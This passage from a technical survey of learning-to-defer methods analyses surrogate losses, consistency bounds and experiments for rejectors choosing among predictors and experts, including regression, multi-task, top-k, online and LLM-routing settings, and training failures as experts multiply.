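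The same thing happens with noisy labels. In the first X-ray example, the predictor, the general doctor and the specialist are right with probabilities 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. Their expected weights are $-0.45$, $-0.35$ and $-0.10$, and the expected logistic loss is

$$0.45\log q_0+0.35\log q_1+0.10\log q_2.$$

This has no minimum, because it goes to minus infinity when any of the three probabilities goes to zero, even the probability of the specialist, who should get the scan.

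One might try to keep the logarithm and accept any correct option, as the replacement loss of Mozannar and colleagues does in single-stage training. With error-based costs, the loss would be $-\log$ of the total probability of the correct options, leaving out examples where nobody is right. By the same argument as there, it is realizable consistent even with overlapping experts. But it is not Bayes-consistent for two or more experts. Consider an input with these probabilities:

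| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the predictor | 0.10 |
| Predictor and first expert | 0.20 |
| Predictor and second expert | 0.20 |
| Only the first expert | 0.25 |
| Only the second expert | 0.25 |

The predictor is right half the time and each expert 45% of the time, so the predictor should answer. Minimizing this loss gives the predictor a probability of 0.27 and each expert about 0.365, so the system defers. The loss favors options that are right when the others are wrong. That would make sense for a team whose members all answer, but this system picks only one of them.

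### A loss that needs no condition

The difficulty disappears with $\Psi(t)=1-t$, which corresponds to the mean absolute error. Let $C=\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j$, so that $v_j=C-c_j-J+1$. Because the probabilities sum to one, $\sum_j(1-q_j)=J$, and the loss becomes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}v_j(1-q_j)=J(C-J+1)-C+\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_jq_j=\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_jq_j+(J-1)(C-J).$$

The last term does not depend on the rejector. The rest is the expected deferral loss of a system that picks option $j$ with probability $q_j$. This loss is never negative, whatever the signs of the weights $v_j$.

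The single-stage argument then gives realizable consistency and the bound

$$\text{excess deferral loss}\le(J+1)\,t.$$

Mao and colleagues (2025) state this bound only under their condition on the costs, but the condition is unnecessary for this choice of $\Psi$.

The 2023 family already contained this loss. Its version with the mean absolute error is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}(1-c_j)(1-q_j)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_jq_j+J-C,$$

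which differs from the 2025 loss only by a term that the rejector cannot affect. The 2025 paper lists the two-stage losses of 2023 as lacking realizable consistency. That is correct for the logistic version, as the three-input example shows, but not for this one when the predictor's score is fixed at zero. (In the score-based version, scaling only the experts' scores can change the decisions, and the argument fails.)

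The price is again the weak gradient of the mean absolute error, which makes training slow to correct the rejector's worst mistakes.

The functions $\Psi(t)=(1-t^\nu)/\nu$ with $0<\nu<1$ lie between the mean absolute error and the logistic loss. They are finite at $t=0$, so the loss has a lower bound even with negative weights. The weights $v_j$ are in the same order as the options' expected accuracies. Checking the possible signs of the weights shows that minimizing the expected loss always gives the best option the highest probability. When every weight is positive, the minimizing probabilities increase with the weights, and when every weight is negative, all the probability goes to the best option. These losses are therefore Bayes-consistent without the 2025 condition. They are also realizable consistent if some perfect rejector never relies on breaking ties.

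Their gradient is also stronger. If the only correct option has a probability of 0.01, the slope with respect to its score is about 0.04 at $\nu=0.7$, four times that of the mean absolute error. However, negative weights create a new problem for training. In the first X-ray example, the loss is, apart from a constant and a factor,

$$0.45\,q_0^{0.7}+0.35\,q_1^{0.7}+0.10\,q_2^{0.7}.$$

The expression is smallest at $q_2=1$, which sends the scan to the specialist. But $q_0=1$ is also a local minimum, since moving 1% of the probability from the predictor to the specialist raises the expression from 0.450 to 0.451. Gradient descent that starts near $q_0=1$ can therefore get stuck there. The mean absolute error doesn't have this problem because it decreases linearly as probability moves to a better option.

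As of late 2026, no published theorem appears to remove the condition for the logistic version of the 2025 loss. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues still cited the 2025 paper for realizable consistency in two-stage training and mentioned no later extension. Their own router loss is linear in the router's probabilities, like $\sum_jc_jq_j$, so it does not get negative weights when several classifiers are correct. Montreuil and colleagues instead train each expert's score only on whether that expert is right, an approach that relates to the training problems caused by large numbers of experts.

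### Faster rates when the choice is clear

In 2025, Mao and colleagues also studied intermediate cases, between realizable and arbitrary distributions, where the best option is usually better than the others by a clear margin.

They define the margin $\gamma(x)$ as the difference between the second-lowest and the lowest expected cost at $x$. In the first X-ray example, the expected costs are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.15, so the margin is 0.25. A low-noise condition, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, limits how often the margin is small:

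$$\Pr\big(\gamma(X)\le t\big)\le B\,t^{\tau/(1-\tau)}\quad\text{for all }t>0,$$

where $B>0$ and $0\le\tau<1$. A larger $\tau$ means fewer close decisions. At $\tau=\tfrac12$ and $B=1$, for example, at most 5% of inputs have a margin of 0.05 or less.

The theorem starts from a square-root bound at each input and assumes that the rejector class can match the best possible deferral loss. The excess deferral loss is then at most a constant times

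$$\big(\text{excess surrogate loss}+\text{its minimizability gap}\big)^{1/(2-\tau)}.$$

The exponent rises from $\tfrac12$ without the condition to $\tfrac23$ at $\tau=\tfrac12$, and approaches 1 as $\tau$ does.

The case where every margin is at least some fixed $\gamma_0$ shows where the improvement comes from. A rejector that picks the wrong option at $x$ has a regret of at least $\gamma_0$ there, so its regret is at most its squared regret divided by $\gamma_0$. For the 2025 logistic loss with error-based costs, the bound is $2\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the surrogate's regret, so the squared regret is at most $4t$. Combining the two inequalities gives a linear bound, $4t/\gamma_0$. The table shows the three limits for an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001 and no minimizability gap.

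| Assumption about the margin | Limit on the excess deferral loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.020 |
| $\tau=\tfrac12$, $B=1$ | 0.007 |
| At least 0.1 at every input | 0.004 |

Mao and colleagues describe these results as lying between H-consistency bounds and realizable consistency. They also call the realizable case a special case of a fixed margin, but this does not hold when experts overlap. In the three-input example, the predictor and the expert are both right at $x=10$, so the lowest and second-lowest costs are both zero. The margin is therefore zero on 97% of inputs, and the fixed-margin condition fails for every $\tau>0$, although a perfect rejector exists.

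This can easily be fixed by defining the margin to compare the best option only with strictly worse ones, since choosing between two equally good options does no harm. The margin in the three-input example is then 1 everywhere that a mistake is possible, and the 2023 logistic loss has a limit of $4\cdot0.018\approx0.07$ instead of 0.27. The limit is still not zero because the minimizability gap remains, and the trained rejector does make errors. Clear margins make a bound shrink faster, but they do not make a surrogate realizable consistent.

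### The two-stage experiments of 2025

Mao and colleagues compared the logistic versions of their 2023 and 2025 losses on four image datasets. They added a third expert to the two simulated experts from their single-stage test. The third is right only on the remaining 40% of the classes. The rejector, a ResNet-16, learned to choose among the three experts. The results list no separate predictor, and the three experts' shares of the images add up to 100%. The table gives the system's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

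| Data set | Loss of 2023 | Loss of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92% | 93.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99% | 68.70% |
| SVHN | 96.30% | 96.47% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81% | 46.62% |

The new loss did slightly better on every data set. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was 0.71 percentage points, larger than the standard deviations across runs (0.19 and 0.23). But exactly one expert is right on each image, so both losses reduce to $-\log q_k$ for that expert, and the change in weights that distinguishes them cannot explain the improvement. A difference in how the networks produce their scores might explain it. For example, one option's score is fixed under the 2023 loss, while all scores are learned under the 2025 loss.

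To choose well among these experts, a rejector must recognize which of three groups an image's class belongs to. All classes are equally common in Tiny ImageNet, so always choosing the third expert would give an accuracy of about 40%. Both trained rejectors improved on this by only about six percentage points. They also divided the images differently. With the 2023 loss, the first expert received 37% of the images and the second 29%. With the 2025 loss, the shares were 27% and 38%.

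Mao and colleagues write that they aimed to match the older losses on these data sets, and that the new losses have an advantage in the realizable case. However, their only experiment on data with a known perfect system used single-stage training. They call overlapping expertise an important subject for future experiments. A two-stage test would need experts who are often right on the same images and a rejector class known to contain a perfect rejector, as in the three-input example.

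## Two-stage guarantees beyond plain classification, 2024–2026

The second stage of two-stage training needs only one number for each option on each training example, the loss from letting that option answer, so the answer can be a class, a price or a box drawn around an object. From 2024 on, researchers used this to extend the 2023 construction to other tasks. Some of their theorems cover the predictor and rejector together, while others cover only the rejector for a given predictor.

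### Regression with several experts

A regression model outputs a number, such as the strength of a type of concrete. The score-based formulation does not apply here, because there are no class scores to compare with the experts' scores, but a separate rejector still works. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, replaced the 0-1 error with a bounded regression loss, such as the squared error. If expert $j$ answers $m_j(x)$ and charges a fee $\beta_j$, the costs are

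$$c_0=(h(x)-y)^2,\qquad c_j=(m_j(x)-y)^2+\beta_j.$$

These costs can be far above 1, which would make the 2023 weights $1-c_j$ negative. The new second-stage loss instead weights each option by the total cost of all the others:

$$L_h(r,x,y)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\ell(r,x,j),\qquad \tau_j=\sum_{i\neq j}c_i.$$

Suppose the predictor has a squared error of 9, the first expert has an error of 4 and a fee of 1, and the second has an error of 1 and a fee of 5. The costs are 9, 5 and 6, so the weights are 11, 15 and 14, and the first expert gets the input. The weights are never negative, but they become more alike as experts are added. With error-based costs and ten experts, if only one of the eleven options is right, it has a weight of 10 and each wrong option has a weight of 9.

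Mao and colleagues proved two bounds for this loss. The first holds for any frozen predictor and concerns only the rejector. Let $B_0$ be the largest possible regression loss of the predictor and $B_j$ the largest possible cost of expert $j$. With the logistic loss, the excess over the best rejector for that predictor is at most

$$\sqrt{2J\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{J}B_j\Big)\,(\varepsilon_2+\mathcal M_{L_h})},$$

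where $\varepsilon_2$ is again the excess second-stage loss. The second bound covers the pair. It adds one term for the predictor, namely its excess regression loss within $\mathcal H$ plus the minimizability gap of that loss.

Unlike the bound for classification, this one has no denominator that can be zero. Its predictor term also has no square root, because the first stage minimizes the same squared error that the deferral loss counts.

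The earlier two-group example with squared error shows the difference. The first stage chose $\theta=0.4$ for every input, while the best pair uses $\theta=1$ and defers group A. The predictor's term in the bound is its average squared distance from the best possible prediction, $0.6\cdot0.16+0.4\cdot0.36=0.24$. The true excess is 0.144 because the expert handles group A. For the classification version of this example, the 2023 bound allowed an excess of 1.16, while the true excess was 0.4.

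The rejector's term is larger than in the corrected classification bound. If every cost is at most 1, it equals $\sqrt{2J(J+1)t}$ with $t=\varepsilon_2+\mathcal M_{L_h}$, compared with $\sqrt{2(J+1)t}$ for classification. With ten experts, it is about 3.2 times as large.

For regression, Mao and colleagues also proved a consistency bound for joint training with several experts and a separate rejector. This case remains open for classification. Regression is easier because the squared error is already smooth, so the predictor needs no surrogate loss.

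They compared the two orders of training on three public data sets, using linear predictors and rejectors. The experts were neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The table gives the system's mean squared error without fees, averaged over three random splits of the data.

| Data set | Predictor alone | Training | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
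| Airfoil | 23.35 | Two-stage | 18.64 | 13.33 | 8.81 |
| | | Joint | 18.98 | 13.16 | 8.53 |
| Housing | 22.72 | Two-stage | 16.26 | 14.82 | 12.02 |
| | | Joint | 14.85 | 14.75 | 12.43 |
| Concrete | 120.20 | Two-stage | 114.73 | 44.46 | 36.75 |
| | | Joint | 104.38 | 41.08 | 37.83 |

Joint training had lower error in six of the nine comparisons. Mao and colleagues attribute this to first-stage errors that carry over into the second stage. Their explanation fits the bound, since a linear predictor can be far from the best possible one. However, most of the differences in error are smaller than the variation between splits.

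### One agent for two tasks

An object detector has to name each object and also locate it, and it makes little sense to take the name from one model and the location from another. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, therefore gave each option a single cost for both tasks:

$$c_j=\lambda_{\mathrm{cla}}\cdot(\text{classification error})+\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}\cdot(\text{regression error})+\beta_j.$$

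The two factors $\lambda$ set the importance of each task, and there is no fee for using the model itself. The second-stage loss uses the same weights $\tau_j$ as in regression.

Their theorem again covers the pair, with a separate term for the frozen model's excess cost. The rejector's term is $W\,\Gamma(t/W)$, where $W$ is the sum of the expected weights at an input, which equals $J$ times the expected total cost of all the options. Because this term is concave in $W$ and $t$ together, we can use the average of $W$ over all inputs, so accurate experts tighten the bound. With error rates of 30% for the model and 10% for each of two experts, $W$ averages $2\cdot0.5=1$, while the worst-case constant in the regression bound is 6.

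Montreuil and colleagues conclude that the procedure is Bayes-consistent by assuming that the frozen model's excess cost over the best possible model goes to zero, which they call reasonable because the model was trained offline. But if a model is the best possible function of $x$, no expert who sees only $x$ can have a lower expected cost on any input, so there is never a reason to defer. Under this assumption, deferral can help only when an expert has information that is not in $x$, such as a doctor who has the patient's records. When the experts are larger models that read the same input, the useful guarantee is the one for the rejector alone.

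Their first experiment, which is of this kind, used Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with objects from 20 categories. The frozen model and the two experts were detectors of the same design that required 12.2, 134.4 and 280.3 GFLOPS (billions of operations), respectively. The experts' fees were proportional to these figures, so the large detector's fee was about 2.1 times the medium one's. At low fees, the rejector never used the medium detector, because the large one was more accurate and its fee was only slightly higher. When the large detector's fee reached 0.15, the rejector used all three detectors, and from 0.2 upward it shifted from the large detector to the medium one.

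The second experiment used MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to predict patients' mortality and length of stay. Montreuil and colleagues divided the patients into six clusters and simulated two experts. Each expert was right about mortality in three clusters and about length of stay in three. The first was right about both in only one cluster, and the second in that cluster and one other. The table compares three rejectors, each of which sends the whole case to one agent.

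| Rejector trained on | Mortality accuracy | Length-of-stay loss | Kept by model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality only | 71.3% | 1.45 | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Length of stay only | 50.7% | 1.18 | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| Both | 70.0% | 1.28 | 66% | 12% | 22% |

If both tasks count equally, the combined rejector has the lowest total loss, at 1.58 compared with 1.74 and 1.67. But this comparison assumes that one agent must make both predictions. A hospital that could send the two questions to different agents would do better on both tasks by using the first rejector for mortality (71.3% accuracy) and the second for length of stay (a loss of 1.18). The combined rejector is useful when the tasks can't be separated, as in object detection.

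### Asking several experts, or asking fewer in training

A hospital may want two opinions on a scan. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) extends deferral to this case by sending each input to the $k$ most cost-effective options, which can include the predictor. The surrogate does not depend on $k$, so the same trained rejector works for every $k$. This is possible if the loss is the sum of the costs of everyone consulted. The best group is then the $k$ options with the lowest expected costs, which a rejector can find if it ranks all the options correctly. For the first X-ray, without fees, the best pair is the specialist and the general doctor. However, a sum of costs does not reflect whether two experts make the same mistakes, which matters if the system combines their answers by a vote.

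Montreuil and colleagues state the two-stage result relative to the hypothesis classes of both the rejector and the predictor. When costs are summed, a frozen predictor's excess error again raises the system's loss by at most the amount of that error. In a companion paper, *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025), the same group recommends joint training whenever the predictor can be retrained, because the predictor and rejector can then adapt to each other.

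Training a rejector normally requires every expert's answer on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to at most one answer per example. The algorithm keeps a set of rejectors that still look good, picks an expert at random, and is more likely to query that expert when the remaining rejectors disagree about the example. An answer that had a 10% chance of being requested counts ten times, which keeps the estimated loss correct on average. The frozen predictor is one of the experts, and the costs are based on errors.

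The main theorem bounds only the rejector's excess surrogate loss within a finite class. Bounding the deferral loss also requires a consistency theorem and its minimizability gap. The theorem's bound is also loose. With three experts, 2,048 candidate rejectors and 100,000 examples, it is 0.46 at 95% confidence, for a loss scaled between 0 and 1.

A second theorem bounds the number of queries, assuming that at least one expert has zero cost on every example. The bound grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ examples if the best surrogate loss is zero, and in proportion to $T$ otherwise. With the 2023 logistic loss, the best surrogate loss cannot be near zero when two experts are often right on the same example, so overlapping expertise weakens this result too.

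On ten public data sets, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of full training with 35–40% of the queries for two-class problems and less than 30% for the others. Part of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per example, which by itself limits queries to 50% with two experts and to below 4% with the 26 experts in one data set.

### Experts who come and go

All the results so far assume a fixed group of experts and fixed training data. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works. In each round, the system receives an input and the list of available experts, then chooses a class or one of those experts. The only feedback is whether that answer was right and what it cost, so a wrong prediction does not reveal the correct class.

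A single linear function scores the $K$ classes and $J$ experts, and both the choice and the loss exclude unavailable experts. Training is joint, with no frozen components, and the guarantee concerns the regret of the whole system. This regret, $R_T$, is the system's total expected deferral loss over $T$ rounds minus that of the best fixed scoring function in hindsight.

To learn about options it would not otherwise choose, the system picks one at random with probability $\gamma_t$ in round $t$. As in budgeted training, it gives rarely chosen options more weight to compensate. If the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero, the regret satisfies

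$$\frac{R_T}{T}\ \le\ \bar S\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{R_T^{\mathrm{sur}}}{T\,\bar S}\right)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t.$$

Here $R_T^{\mathrm{sur}}$ is the regret measured with the surrogate loss. The factor $\bar S$ is the average total weight of the available options, where each class is weighted by its probability and each expert by one minus its expected cost. The first term is the familiar consistency bound, and the second is what exploration adds to the bound.

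For the constrained hinge loss, $\Gamma(u)=u$. Dang and colleagues set $\gamma_t=t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half, and prove that the expected regret is at most on the order of $(K+J)^{3/2}\,T^{2/3}$ times bounds on the sizes of the inputs and the scoring function's parameters. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the factor as $K+J$, without the 3/2 power.) The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, but slowly. The system explores in about 3% of the first 100,000 rounds.

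The zero-gap assumption is hard to satisfy with linear scores. With six options, the expected hinge loss is generally lowest when the best option scores 5 and each of the others scores $-1$. If the best option changes along a continuous range of inputs, the scores would have to jump at that point, which linear functions cannot do.

Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate of $\sqrt T$ for streams on which one option has at least a share $1-1/\sqrt T$ of the total weight in every round. This condition holds only where deferring is never worthwhile. The class probabilities add up to one and an expert's weight is at most one, so an expert's share can never exceed one half, and the dominant option must be a class. The weights of all available experts can then add up to at most $1/(\sqrt T-1)$, or about 0.01 for 10,000 rounds.

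Experts may also become more or less reliable over time, but regret is still measured against one fixed function, so low regret does not mean good performance if no fixed function performs well as the experts change. In a test on 100,000 news articles in four categories, three simulated experts changed in specialty and availability. The system's accuracy rose as it processed more articles, and the experts it consulted were usually right on the articles it sent them. The test used a different step-size rule from the theorem.

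### When one expert is usually the best choice

If one expert is best on most inputs, a rejector may learn to ignore the specialists. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, addressed this with a method called MILD, in which all the experts are frozen models and only the rejector learns. A guarantee for the rejector is then all that one can ask for. Their second-stage loss is

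$$\sum_k w_k\,\log\sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{u_i(x)-u_k(x)}{\rho_k}\Big),$$

where $u_k$ is the score of expert $k$ and $w_k$ is a weight such as $1-c_k$ or $\tau_k$. The margin $\rho_k$ is larger for experts who are often the best choice, roughly in proportion to the cube root of how often. If one expert is best on 70% of inputs and another on 10%, the first has a margin about 1.9 times as large.

Cortes and colleagues state a bound of $\sqrt{2t}$ on the excess deferral loss for any positive margins, with costs scaled to be at most 1, but this bound cannot hold when the margins differ. With two experts, the minimizer of the expected loss chooses the one with the larger ratio of expected weight to margin, as the slope of that loss at equal scores shows. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the margins are 2 and 1, the ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, so the trained system chooses the second expert, which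 is the worse one. Unequal margins correct a bias that arises with limited data, but they introduce another that more data will not remove.

The bias does little harm when one expert is clearly best on each input. In the image experiments, Cortes and colleagues simulated three experts who covered 70%, 20% and 10% of the data. Compared with the 2023 loss, MILD reduced the error from 5.2% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10, from 4.7% to 2.5% on SVHN, and from 34.9% to 33.7% on Tiny ImageNet, where it also raised the third expert's share of the images from 0.04% to 10.07%. MILD also used the weights $\tau_k$ instead of $1-c_k$, so the margins may not account for the whole improvement.

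### Frozen language models and adaptive inference

Few users of a large language model can retrain it, so choosing among several models is a natural use of deferral. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) applies deferral to finding the passage of a text that answers a question, using a pool of models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues' router loss belongs to adaptive inference, a broader field concerned with using more computation only on the inputs that need it.

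Liu and colleagues tested their loss on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using three frozen LLaMA 3 models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The router chooses a model based only on the question, and a small classifier turns that model's answer into the final prediction. The router and the small classifiers are trained together. The experiment used three sets of penalties for using the models, measured in the same units as the error rate.

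| Price list | 1 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| High | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At the high prices, the 70-billion-parameter model is worth using instead of the smallest one only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. At the low prices, the smallest model was more accurate on the questions it received than on the whole data set, so the router was sending it easier questions. As prices rose, the smallest model received more questions, including harder ones, and its accuracy on the questions it received fell. The two larger models were more than 90% accurate on the questions they received.

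The consistency theorem described earlier covers the router and the small classifiers together, and treats the language models' answers as fixed. It does not compare the system with one whose language models were retrained.

Liu and colleagues also proved a bound for cascades, in which the system runs one model after another and decides after each whether to stop. The proof assumes that, given the question and the current model's answer, earlier answers provide no further information about the correct label. For $T$ models and $K$ classes, the excess loss is at most $2^{T-1}(K-1)$ times the excess surrogate loss. With ten models and three classes, this factor is 1,024, compared with 20 when the router chooses a model directly. No smaller constant works in general, because in the worst case the router gives stopping and continuing equal probability at every step. If it always gives one of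 them at least 90% probability, the factor in this example falls to about 5.

Another result covers only the router, with the classifiers already frozen. A correction procedure uses unlabeled examples to check whether another model would do better on a group of similar inputs. It changes the router's decision only when a confidence interval supports the change, so the probability of making a decision worse is at most 5%. On synthetic data, with 1,000 labeled examples for training, another 1,000 for correction and 20,000 unlabeled examples, the procedure fixed more routing errors than it introduced (10.65% against 1.45%).

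## Many experts, 2022–2026: training failures that consistency does not rule out

With limited data and a limited network, training may stop far from the minimum that a consistency theorem describes. Since 2022, researchers have found several consistent losses that fail in this way. They first saw the problem with one expensive expert, and it gets worse with many free ones. Some of these failures damage the predictor, and two-stage training prevents them by freezing the predictor. Others affect the choice among experts and can occur with either order of training.

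### Underfitting with one expensive expert

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that single-stage losses can cause underfitting when deferral carries a high penalty, leaving the classifier less accurate than the same network could be.

For example, the 2020 softmax loss weights each option by how far its cost is below the highest cost among the options. Without a fee, every wrong class has weight zero. With a fee $\beta$, an expert's wrong answer has cost $1+\beta$, so on examples that the expert gets wrong, the true class has weight $1+\beta$ and every wrong class has weight $\beta$.

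Suppose there are 100 classes, the fee is 0.1, and the expert is always wrong on some kind of input whose label is certain. The true class has weight 1.1, and the 99 wrong classes have a total weight of 9.9. At the minimum of the loss, the true class has a softmax probability of 0.10, compared with 0.009 for each wrong class. The true class still has the highest probability, as consistency requires, but training mostly fits the network to probabilities for wrong labels. With ten classes, the true class would have a probability of 0.55.

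Narasimhan and colleagues remedied this with a form of two-stage training, which fits the deferral rule after the classifier. In *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) kept single-stage training and used the network's own intermediate predictions to remove the unwanted weights without losing consistency. These weights disappear when there is no fee, so researchers generally considered that case safe.

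### More experts, worse results

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *When More Experts Hurt* that underfitting also occurs without fees when there are several experts. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was 85% accurate on its own five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Adding an expert cannot raise the best possible error, but the trained systems' error rose as experts were added. The last two rows of the table show PiCCE, a correction that Liu and colleagues proposed.

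| Loss | Error with 4 experts | Error with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Additive log loss | 42.74% | 48.00% |
| One-versus-all | 45.77% | 66.56% |
| PiCCE, log loss | 42.10% | 41.32% |
| PiCCE, one-versus-all | 42.41% | 42.25% |

In 2023, Mao and colleagues generalized the additive log loss, the single-stage loss for several experts. With error-based costs, it is $-\log p_y$ plus a term $-\log p_{K+j}$ for each expert $j$ who is right. Liu and colleagues attribute the underfitting to the sum of the experts' accuracies, $A(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j(x)$. At the loss's minimum, the probability of class $k$ is $\eta_k/(1+A)$, so each new expert shrinks the class probabilities and the differences between them.

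Montreuil and colleagues give an example with two classes, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and an expert who is right 90% of the time. The probabilities that minimize the loss are 0.316 and 0.211 for the classes and 0.474 for the expert. Adding three exact copies of the expert leaves the best decision unchanged but lowers the class probabilities to 0.130 and 0.087.

This flattening cannot be the whole explanation. The ratio between the two class probabilities is still 1.5, so the gap between their scores hasn't changed. The one-versus-all loss estimates each $\eta_k$ separately, so it causes no flattening, yet it had the largest increase in error. Its class scores receive no gradient from the experts, so the extra experts must have affected the classifier through the network layers that all the outputs share.

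### An example that counts seven times

The gradient of the additive log loss suggests another cause. If $n$ experts are right on an example, the loss equals

$$(1+n)\log\sum_{i=1}^{K+J}e^{g_i}-g_y-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}g_{K+j}.$$

The slope of the first term with respect to the score $g_i$ is $(1+n)\,p_i$. The true class and each correct expert also have a slope of $-1$ from the other terms, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i}=(1+n)\,p_i-\mathbf 1[\text{option } i \text{ is right}].$$

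When six of eight experts are right, the factor is 7, so the example counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary classification or if no expert were right. Suppose six experts are right on 90% of examples and none are right on the other 10%. That 10% then gets only 1.6% of the total weight, although only the predictor can get those examples right.

A network that can fit every input perfectly reaches the same minimum however the examples are weighted. A limited network must trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others, and it will fit best the examples on which most experts agree. These examples are often easy, and the choice between predicting and deferring matters little for them.

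The factor overstates the effect late in training, because it multiplies probabilities that shrink as more options share them. In linear models that Montreuil and colleagues had finished training, the average gradient was about the same size with 32 experts as with one (0.61 and 0.59). The largest curvature of the loss, which limits how big a step gradient descent can safely take, rose from 0.82 with one expert to 1.12 with 32, where its theoretical limit is 16.5 if all 32 experts are correct.

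The logistic two-stage surrogate of 2023 has a similar factor, the number of correct options, including the predictor. Freezing the predictor protects it from underfitting, but because of this factor the rejector still learns mostly from examples on which many options are correct. Such examples led a linear rejector to make avoidable mistakes in the earlier three-input case.

### Rewarding only one correct expert

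Liu and colleagues wanted to reward a single expert per example, as if there were only one. Their first idea was to reward the expert with the highest score if that expert is right. But this loss jumps whenever a correct expert overtakes an incorrect one, which makes gradient descent unreliable. PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert", instead rewards the highest-scoring expert among those who are right:

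$$-\log p_y-\log\max_{j:\,m_j=y}p_{K+j},$$

where the second term is absent if no expert is right. This loss is continuous, and no example counts more than twice.

Besides the ImageNet results above, Liu and colleagues found that PiCCE reduced errors on two data sets with real human experts. With eight experts and the log loss, the error fell from 16.72% to 13.35% on MiceBone and from 3.35% to 2.04% on Chaoyang.

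The drawback is that gradient descent now lowers the score of any correct expert who does not have the highest score, because the slope for that expert is $2p_{K+j}$, which is positive. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, a generalist with probability 0.30 and a specialist with probability 0.20 are both right. Their slopes are $-0.40$ and $+0.40$, so the generalist's score rises and the specialist's falls.

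Montreuil and colleagues tested this with linear models and two experts. On 15% of inputs, the specialist is right 75% of the time, while the generalist and the best class prediction are each right 60% of the time, so the system should defer to the specialist. Both experts are right on 55% of these inputs. In five runs, PiCCE never chose the specialist on these inputs.

Liu and colleagues' consistency theorem still covers these rare inputs. It requires that adding the best expert to a group raises the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding any other expert would, whoever is already in the group. With two experts, this means only that one is more accurate than the other.

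The global minimum is in the right place, but the loss also has a local minimum. When the specialist has the higher score, its reward has weight 0.75 and the generalist's has 0.05. When the generalist has the higher score, its reward has weight 0.60 and the specialist's has 0.20. The lowest expected loss is 2.10 in the first case and 2.36 in the second, but a system that starts in the second case has to pass through higher losses to reach the first. On the other 85% of inputs, the generalist is right three times as often as the specialist, which probably puts the generalist ahead early in every run.

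With three experts, even the global minimum of PiCCE's loss can produce a system that never chooses the most accurate expert. Suppose the three options in the earlier table of overlapping answers are all experts. The first is right half the time, and the other two are each right 45% of the time but never on the same case. The loss is lowest when the second and third experts have the highest scores, because between them they cover 90% of cases, so the system never chooses the first. The theorem's condition excludes this example.

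### Losses that are linear in probability

The 2025 single-stage loss with $\Psi(t)=1-t$ rewards all correct options without making them compete with each other. With error-based costs, it equals $1-S$, where $S$ is the total probability of the correct options. Its drawback is again a weak gradient. The total gradient toward the correct options is $S(1-S)$, which is at most $1/4$ and is close to zero when $S$ is.

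Having many experts makes this worse. With ten classes, 32 experts and equal scores at the start of training, each option has a probability of 1/42. If every expert is wrong, the gradient on the true class's score has magnitude 0.023, compared with 0.976 for ordinary cross-entropy over the same options. If all 32 experts are right, the gradients on the correct options' scores total 0.168 in magnitude, about seven times as much. Of that total, 32/33 goes to the experts' scores, so the system learns to defer long before it learns to classify.

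This matches what Montreuil and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10, where the system trained with the linear loss was deferring every image within a few epochs (passes through the data). Mao and colleagues had not seen this collapse with the same loss in their 2025 tests, which used two experts who knew different classes.

### The asymmetric softmax

In 2023, Yuzhou Cao, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that estimates the class probabilities and the experts' accuracies directly. Their asymmetric softmax still uses one set of $K+J$ scores, but converts them in two ways:

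$$\hat\eta_k=\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{g_l}},\qquad \hat\alpha_j=\frac{e^{g_{K+j}}}{e^{g_{K+j}}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}e^{g_k}},$$

where $k^*$ is the class with the highest score. Leaving that class out of the second sum ensures that $\hat\alpha_j$ exceeds the highest class probability exactly when expert $j$ has the higher score. The loss adds the cross-entropy for the classes to a binary log loss for each expert, and its minimum gives the true $\eta_k$ and $\alpha_j$ however many experts there are.

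But the class scores also appear in the formula for $\hat\alpha_j$, so errors in the estimates for the experts change the class scores. In one of Montreuil and colleagues' examples, the true class has a probability of 0.25, so the ordinary slope of its score is $-0.75$. The estimates for four experts are too high by a total of 0.80, and 40% of this, or 0.32, is subtracted from the slope, which becomes $-0.75-0.32=-1.07$. At the minimum such contributions average out to zero, but on a single example they can be as large as the number of experts.

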